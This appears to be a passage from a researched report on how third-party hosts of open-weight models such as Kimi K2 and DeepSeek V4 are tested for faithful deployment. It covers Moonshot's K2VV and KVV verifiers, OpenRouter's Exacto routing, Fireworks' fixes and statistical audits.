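### What Moonshot's own service adds

Some of vLLM's remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned only earlier in the conversation. The official API prevents these calls with the Enforcer, Moonshot's implementation of constrained decoding. According to the K2 technical report, the Enforcer starts when K2 generates the marker that opens a section of tool calls.

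The Enforcer probably explains the official API's perfect schema accuracy. Without such a filter, K2-0905 produced invalid calls about a quarter of the time on both vLLM and SGLang. The Enforcer acts only after K2 has begun a call, so it can't make K2 call a tool when it otherwise wouldn't. A similar filter should therefore raise a host's schema accuracy but have little effect on its trigger similarity.

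Moonshot's service also renames every earlier tool-call identifier to the format K2 expects before the model reads the conversation. This affected the fairness of the test because some test conversations contained irregular identifiers, which Moonshot AI says its own API had generated. The official service corrected them, but a host that ran the published model unchanged passed them to K2 uncorrected. Moonshot later added the missing prefix to the identifiers in the test data.

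Its advice to hosts follows from these problems:

- Use the recommended software versions or newer ones.
- Rename the tool-call identifiers in the conversation history.
- Add constrained decoding, which the README calls "guided encoding".

Nothing in this list concerns quantization, which suggests that Moonshot saw the failures mainly as software problems. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) later attributed a significant portion of the complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores to another cause, wrong sampling settings.

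### Does a low score mean a bad host?

A low score is good evidence that an application built for the official API will work worse on that host, but much weaker evidence of why. Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together all had K2-0905 schema accuracies between 71.96 and 72.86 percent, just below plain SGLang's 73.13. If each had damaged the model in a different way, their scores would probably differ more. They more likely ran ordinary open-source software without constrained decoding. All four also passed the trigger test, which Moonshot uses to judge whether a deployment is correct.

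Groq's perfect schema accuracy and low trigger similarity may have an equally ordinary explanation. Its staff had said that a stricter parser returned an error when K2 produced a faulty call. If vLLM had discarded its 318 invalid calls in the same way, and these were spread evenly over the requests, its schema accuracy would have risen to 100 percent and its trigger similarity would have fallen to about 72 percent, close to Groq's 69.52. Moonshot's script retries failed requests, which would have recovered some of the calls, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Still, a host can improve one score at the expense of the other without changing the model.

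None of this rules out quantization. A host could store the weights in 4 bits and still call tools on mostly the same requests, and a filter would keep the arguments valid. Karvonen and colleagues, who call K2VV's measurements "coarse statistics", developed a more direct test in which the host and the tester use the same random seed. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model to see which token it would have chosen at each step. Faithful copies agree on more than 98 percent of tokens. In their experiments, mainly on much smaller models, the method distinguished 4-bit copies from faithful ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also works without a shared seed if the tester sets the temperature to 0. However, the tester has to run the trusted copy, which for K2 requires at least 16 GPUs.

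*AgentProv* (2026) found that when a host adds its own instructions to the prompt, tests of ordinary text can also wrongly flag an honest host as having substituted another model. The paper proposes comparing how often a service chooses each tool in set situations, which detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. K2VV also looks at tool calls, but it records only one yes-or-no decision per request, which provides much less information for identifying a model.

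High scores can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognize the questions in a fixed test and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. Keeping half the requests unpublished delays this but doesn't prevent it, because a host sees the hidden requests whenever Moonshot tests it. There is no evidence that any K2 host did this, but K2VV relies on hosts not trying to cheat, so it is better suited to finding honest mistakes.

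### How far outsiders can check the results

Moonshot used the results to promote its own service. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* linked to the official API and cited an evaluation by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, as confirmation that this API gives "a major performance boost" in tool calling. But five other hosts matched Moonshot's 100 percent schema accuracy on K2-0905, and Moonshot helped the vLLM engineer repair software that its competitors also use.

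The published script and answers also make it harder to fake a bad score for a competitor, since the competitor can run the same requests and dispute the result. Hosts have less room to challenge the choice of reference. K2VV treats the official API's decision as correct on every request, so a host that made a more sensible decision would still lose points. Outsiders also have less data for K2-0905, where schema accuracy differed most, because Moonshot had not released its request set and EvalScope therefore includes only the 2,000 requests for K2 Thinking.

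## October 2025 to December 2026: how hosts responded and testing widened

Moonshot tested most outside hosts through the OpenRouter marketplace, which was also collecting data of its own, from real traffic. In August 2025 OpenRouter began checking every tool call that came back through its service, as Clark described in *Provider Variance* (2025), a post on the company's blog. It makes three checks:

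- whether the arguments are valid JSON
- whether the request offered a tool of that name
- whether the arguments satisfy the tool's schema

OpenRouter also records how often each host's copy of a model calls a tool when a request offers one. OpenRouter has no official answer to compare each call with. Hosts also serve different customers, so one host may get harder schemas than another. To reduce the effect of these differences, OpenRouter included only part of the traffic from its largest customers, compared hosts within single applications, and checked that the hosts received schemas of about equal complexity.

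By 21 October OpenRouter had checked billions of calls. Clark wrote that hosts differed much more in how often and how accurately they called tools than standard benchmarks would suggest. A chart of several K2 hosts showed that call rates varied, as Moonshot's tables did. OpenRouter published only samples, to give hosts time to improve or dispute the method, so outsiders couldn't check how large the differences were.

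### Exacto

The same day, OpenRouter introduced Exacto, which sent requests only to selected hosts. Developers turned it on by adding ":exacto" to a model's name, and K2-0905 was one of the first five models to have it. To be selected, a host had to be among the most accurate at tool calls, call tools about as often as was normal for the model, and not have been blocked by many users. In *Auto Exacto*, Oliva (2026) reported an improvement of 10 to 20 percent over OpenRouter's default routing on two tool-use benchmarks.

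OpenRouter had to update those lists of hosts by hand. In March 2026 it launched an automatic version, which is on by default for requests that include tools. The system compares hosts about every five minutes on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, and moves outliers to the back of the queue. Tool-call errors fell by 88 percent on the model GLM-5 and by 80 percent on GLM-4.7, from around 8 percent of calls to around 1 percent. They fell by only 16 percent on DeepSeek V3.2. These figures cover about two days, and Oliva gives none for Kimi.

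The error rate also covers only responses that ended in a tool call, according to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation as of late November 2026. If a host's parser misses a call and returns it as plain text, OpenRouter notes the problem but leaves it out of the error rate. The unrepaired vLLM server of autumn 2025 would therefore have scored better on this measure than the repaired one. OpenRouter guarded against this in the original Exacto by checking how often hosts called tools, but that is not one of the three signals the automatic version uses.

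OpenRouter's benchmarks may catch such a host anyway. In one of them, Tau2-Bench Airline, the model has to use an airline's booking tools to help simulated customers, which it can't do if its calls go missing. A host drops in the ranking if its score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline. The baseline is the median score of all hosts during roughly the first 21 days of benchmarking a model. But OpenRouter says hosts vary most just after a model's launch, so a baseline from that period may be too lenient.

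OpenRouter's *Exacto Variant* explains that the ":exacto" suffix now only changes the order in which OpenRouter tries hosts. A weak host can therefore still get a request if the better ones are unavailable. Reordering can also move a conversation to a new host partway through, which loses the cached work on earlier messages. OpenRouter suggests that developers who depend on caching turn the feature off.

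### Whether hosts cut corners

Clark did not believe any host on OpenRouter had "ever intentionally compromised model quality". His main evidence was that differences between hosts shrank quickly. Six days after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found large gaps between hosts on one benchmark. By September 2025, a month later, most hosts scored about the same. Clark said K2 had also improved as hosts tuned their software. Oliva wrote that this took weeks, even though vLLM and SGLang had supported K2 from the first day.

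Oliva blamed tool-call parsers more than quantization, which by itself had no measurable effect on tool calls in OpenRouter's data. DeepInfra, for example, ran DeepSeek V3.1 in 4 bits and scored close to its competitors. This explanation is consistent with the vLLM repairs of autumn 2025, which left the weights unchanged.

However, OpenRouter depends on these hosts for its business, so it has reason to think well of them. Its evidence shows that most early faults could be fixed, but doesn't rule out that some hosts saved money at the customer's expense. The operator of Glama, another service that routes requests, wrote on Hacker News that it had dropped all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". This is only one operator's claim, but it directly contradicts OpenRouter's view.

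### Fireworks and K2.5

Fireworks had perfect schema accuracy in both of Moonshot's November 2025 tables, but it still had to fix several faults when it began serving K2.5 in early 2026. It described them in *The Benchmark Gap*.

In about 1 percent of the affected requests, K2.5 generated the end-of-response token while still reasoning, so the caller never got a tool call. Fireworks now blocks this and other special tokens until the model reaches the marker that opens the tool-call section. Fireworks says the official API has a similar safeguard. Unlike the original Enforcer, this safeguard acts before a call begins, so a host without it can lose whole calls.

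Another fault came from the conversation history. Some client software fills an unused reasoning field with a null value, and the chat template printed this in the prompt as the word "None". If the word appeared several times, K2.5 could start to repeat it, and its tool calls became less reliable. Fireworks now deletes the empty field before it builds the prompt.

On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty replies with status code 200 (success) instead of 429 (too many requests). Client programs usually retry after a 429 but not after a 200, so these requests failed silently. Fireworks corrected the codes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong status codes and empty error messages among the ways a seemingly compatible service can fail. The researchers studied late-2025 traffic through AI Ping, a routing service run by their own company.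 They found that hosts' list prices for the same model varied less than their speed, context length and error handling, but they did not measure answer quality.

Fireworks also warned that constrained decoding can cause faults. A filter that enforces one field order breaks a model that writes valid arguments in another order. K2.5 was still unstable when it combined reasoning with tool calls. Fireworks attributed this to the model and was discussing it with Moonshot. K2VV tests K2.5 with reasoning turned off, so a host can pass without anyone noticing the instability.

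Fireworks and Moonshot disagreed about sampling settings. Moonshot wanted hosts to reject any request that changed the recommended temperature or top-p (a setting that excludes the least probable tokens). Fireworks uses Moonshot's values as defaults but lets customers change them, as it does with its other models. Fireworks still reported matching the official API's results on KVV, the successor to K2VV.

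Much less is known about how Groq, Together, Baseten, Nebius and DeepInfra responded to their K2VV scores. None of them is known to have described what it changed after November 2025, and Moonshot AI's README contains no later results that would show whether they improved.

### From K2VV to KVV

Wrong sampling settings had caused many of the complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores, so Moonshot made its own API reject wrong settings in thinking mode and check that callers sent back the model's earlier reasoning. Moonshot then found a large gap between the official API and an outside host on a benchmark it calls LiveBenchmark. Tests of other hosts showed that such gaps were widespread. The company worried that users who couldn't tell a weak model from a badly run one would lose trust in open models.

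Its answer was Kimi Vendor Verifier, or KVV, which was in use by February 2026 and which Moonshot announced with K2.6 in April. It consists of six checks:

| Check | Task | Faults it targets | Official API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | Sampling settings that the host fails to enforce | Must pass first |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A broken image pipeline | 91.0 |
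| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Cache bugs and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| K2VV | Tool calls | Missed, unnecessary or invalid calls | Used as reference |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing software bugs | Failures over a whole coding task | Not given |

Moonshot did not release the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate test environment. The AIME check allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens, so small errors can accumulate. Moonshot averages 32 attempts at each of the 2025 competition's 30 problems, for a total of 960 answers. If these were independent, chance would typically move the average by about 0.4 points, so a host that scored two points below the official API would probably have a real fault. But Moonshot's announcement gives no pass marks for the new benchmarks, so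 hosts have to set their own.

EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes an adaptation of the pre-verification check. It sends the host forbidden values for five settings, including temperature and top-p, and the host should return an error each time. Fireworks accepts such values by design, so it would fail, and its claim to have matched the official API presumably refers to the benchmark scores. A host can therefore run the model faithfully and still fail KVV's first check. A host that enforces Moonshot's rule could have trouble elsewhere, since OpenRouter runs its benchmarks at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, and the rule would forbid both if OpenRouter used them on Kimi.

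Running all the checks in sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, so KVV is better suited to testing a new installation than to constant monitoring. Moonshot also promised to maintain a public leaderboard of results and to give hosts early access to new models so they could find faults before their customers did.

Moonshot seems to have kept the first promise. It held back K3's weights for 11 days after announcing the model, a gap the vLLM team had proposed. The vLLM team wrote that selected partners were testing the software during this time and that "vendor verification" was among the final steps, but did not say whether this meant KVV.

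As of early December 2026, there is no sign of the leaderboard or of public KVV scores for K3 or K3.1 Pro. According to Good First Issue's August 2026 listing, *MoonshotAI repositories*, Moonshot had last changed KVV's code on 24 February but had updated checkpoint-engine on 12 August. The tool-call test would also need changes for K3, because Moonshot tested K2.5 with reasoning off and K3 always reasons, according to the Kimi K3 model card.

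### Similar tools from other developers

MiniMax, another Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released its own tool, MiniMax-Provider-Verifier, and credits K2VV for the definition of trigger similarity. Its results for outside hosts run from December 2025 to February 2026. The tool labels each test request with whether a tool call is expected, so it depends less than K2VV on the official service's decisions.

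MiniMax's service is also far more consistent across repeated tests than Moonshot's, probably because fewer of the test requests are borderline. Its lowest trigger similarity in ten tests was 98.2 percent, compared with an average of 84 percent for K2-0905, so MiniMax could set its pass mark at 98 percent. In January 2026, most hosts of its M2.1 model scored above 97 percent. GMICloud scored 81.37 percent, which would have been a pass for K2-0905 on K2VV, and failed to answer 16 percent of the requests even after retries.

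Other checks target particular mistakes. One tests whether the model answers in a less common language when asked to. When MiniMax ran M2.1 on vLLM without top-k, a setting that limits sampling to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, the score on this check fell from 90 to 60 percent. Another check detects hosts that sort a tool's parameters alphabetically, which can make complicated schemas harder for the model to follow.

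MiniMax's official service has sometimes missed the company's own pass mark of 98 percent for schema accuracy. It scored 96.61 percent on M2.1 and 97.26 percent on M2.5, while the host SiliconFlow scored 98.68 percent on M2.5. Since April 2026 MiniMax has published only its own scores, so readers can no longer use its tables to choose a host.

The AI company FLock adapted K2VV to work with any model that uses OpenAI's request format. The README of FLock's *Vendor Verifier* includes an example that compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with stored answers from K2-0905. GPT-4o scored 61 percent on trigger similarity and 100 percent on schema accuracy. A different model therefore agreed with K2 more often than Nebius's copy of K2 did in November 2025, so even a very low score isn't proof that a host has substituted another model.

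### Independent audits

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent audited hosts of another company's model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Their method, Ventor-QTest, used random digit choices rather than tool calls. They asked the model to choose a digit using 12 fixed prompts, each of which specified the options and sometimes the odds. They sent each prompt 50 times to the official DeepSeek service and to six other services hosting the model, and compared each digit's frequency with the probabilities the official service reported.

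The measure they used is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the official model chooses option *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and a host chooses it with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> ln(*q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

*D* is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If the official model chose evenly between two digits and a host chose one of them 75 percent of the time, *D* would be 0.13. After subtracting the amount expected from chance, Wu and colleagues got an average of almost exactly zero for the official service. The six other hosts ranged from 0.12 for DeepInfra to 0.57 for Alibaba's cloud, and chance could not explain any of these results. Testing one host took 600 one-token requests and cost about a third of a cent.

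However, these differences were a poor guide to how well the hosts performed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7 and 74.7 percent, and the gaps between their scores were within the margin of error. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, two of the six outside services did better than the official one. Alibaba's, which diverged most, solved 50.6 percent of the tasks, compared with the official service's 53.9 percent.

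DigitalOcean did worst on Terminal-Bench, at 37.1 percent. It also had the most extreme results in a separate test, in which the official model rated how surprising each host's longer outputs were. Wu and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into four groups by how many model requests each one usually took:

| Task group | DigitalOcean passed | Average of five other services | DigitalOcean timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
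| Fewest requests | 82.6% | 76.5% | 4 |
| Second group | 31.8% | 62.7% | 10 |
| Third group | 18.2% | 37.3% | 16 |
| Most requests | 13.6% | 28.2% | 17 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that long tasks give a rare but serious deviation more chances to ruin the result. The table only weakly supports this. The other services also did much worse on long tasks, and DigitalOcean was furthest behind in the second group rather than the last. Of its 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, so it may simply have been too slow. The researchers also ran the benchmark and the audit at different times, and acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

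Even a clear statistical difference may be harmless. Karvonen and colleagues explain that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which changes with the hardware and the number of requests a server handles at once. They cite an experiment in which sending the same prompt to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. Their method therefore sets its threshold using several honest installations, for example on different types of GPU. Ventor-QTest allows for random sampling but not for these rounding differences. The divergences it found look too large for rounding alone, but a different top-p could also have caused them, and the saved data don't include that setting.

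Official services can have faults too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and prevented the most probable tokens from being chosen. A test that used a service with such a bug as its reference would have given correct hosts lower scores.

A dishonest host could recognize Ventor-QTest's prompts, as it could K2VV's. Wu and colleagues put a new random code in each of their longer tests, which stops a host from preparing answers in advance but not from recognizing the type of request. OpenRouter's checks on live calls are harder to cheat in this way, because the requests come from real customers.
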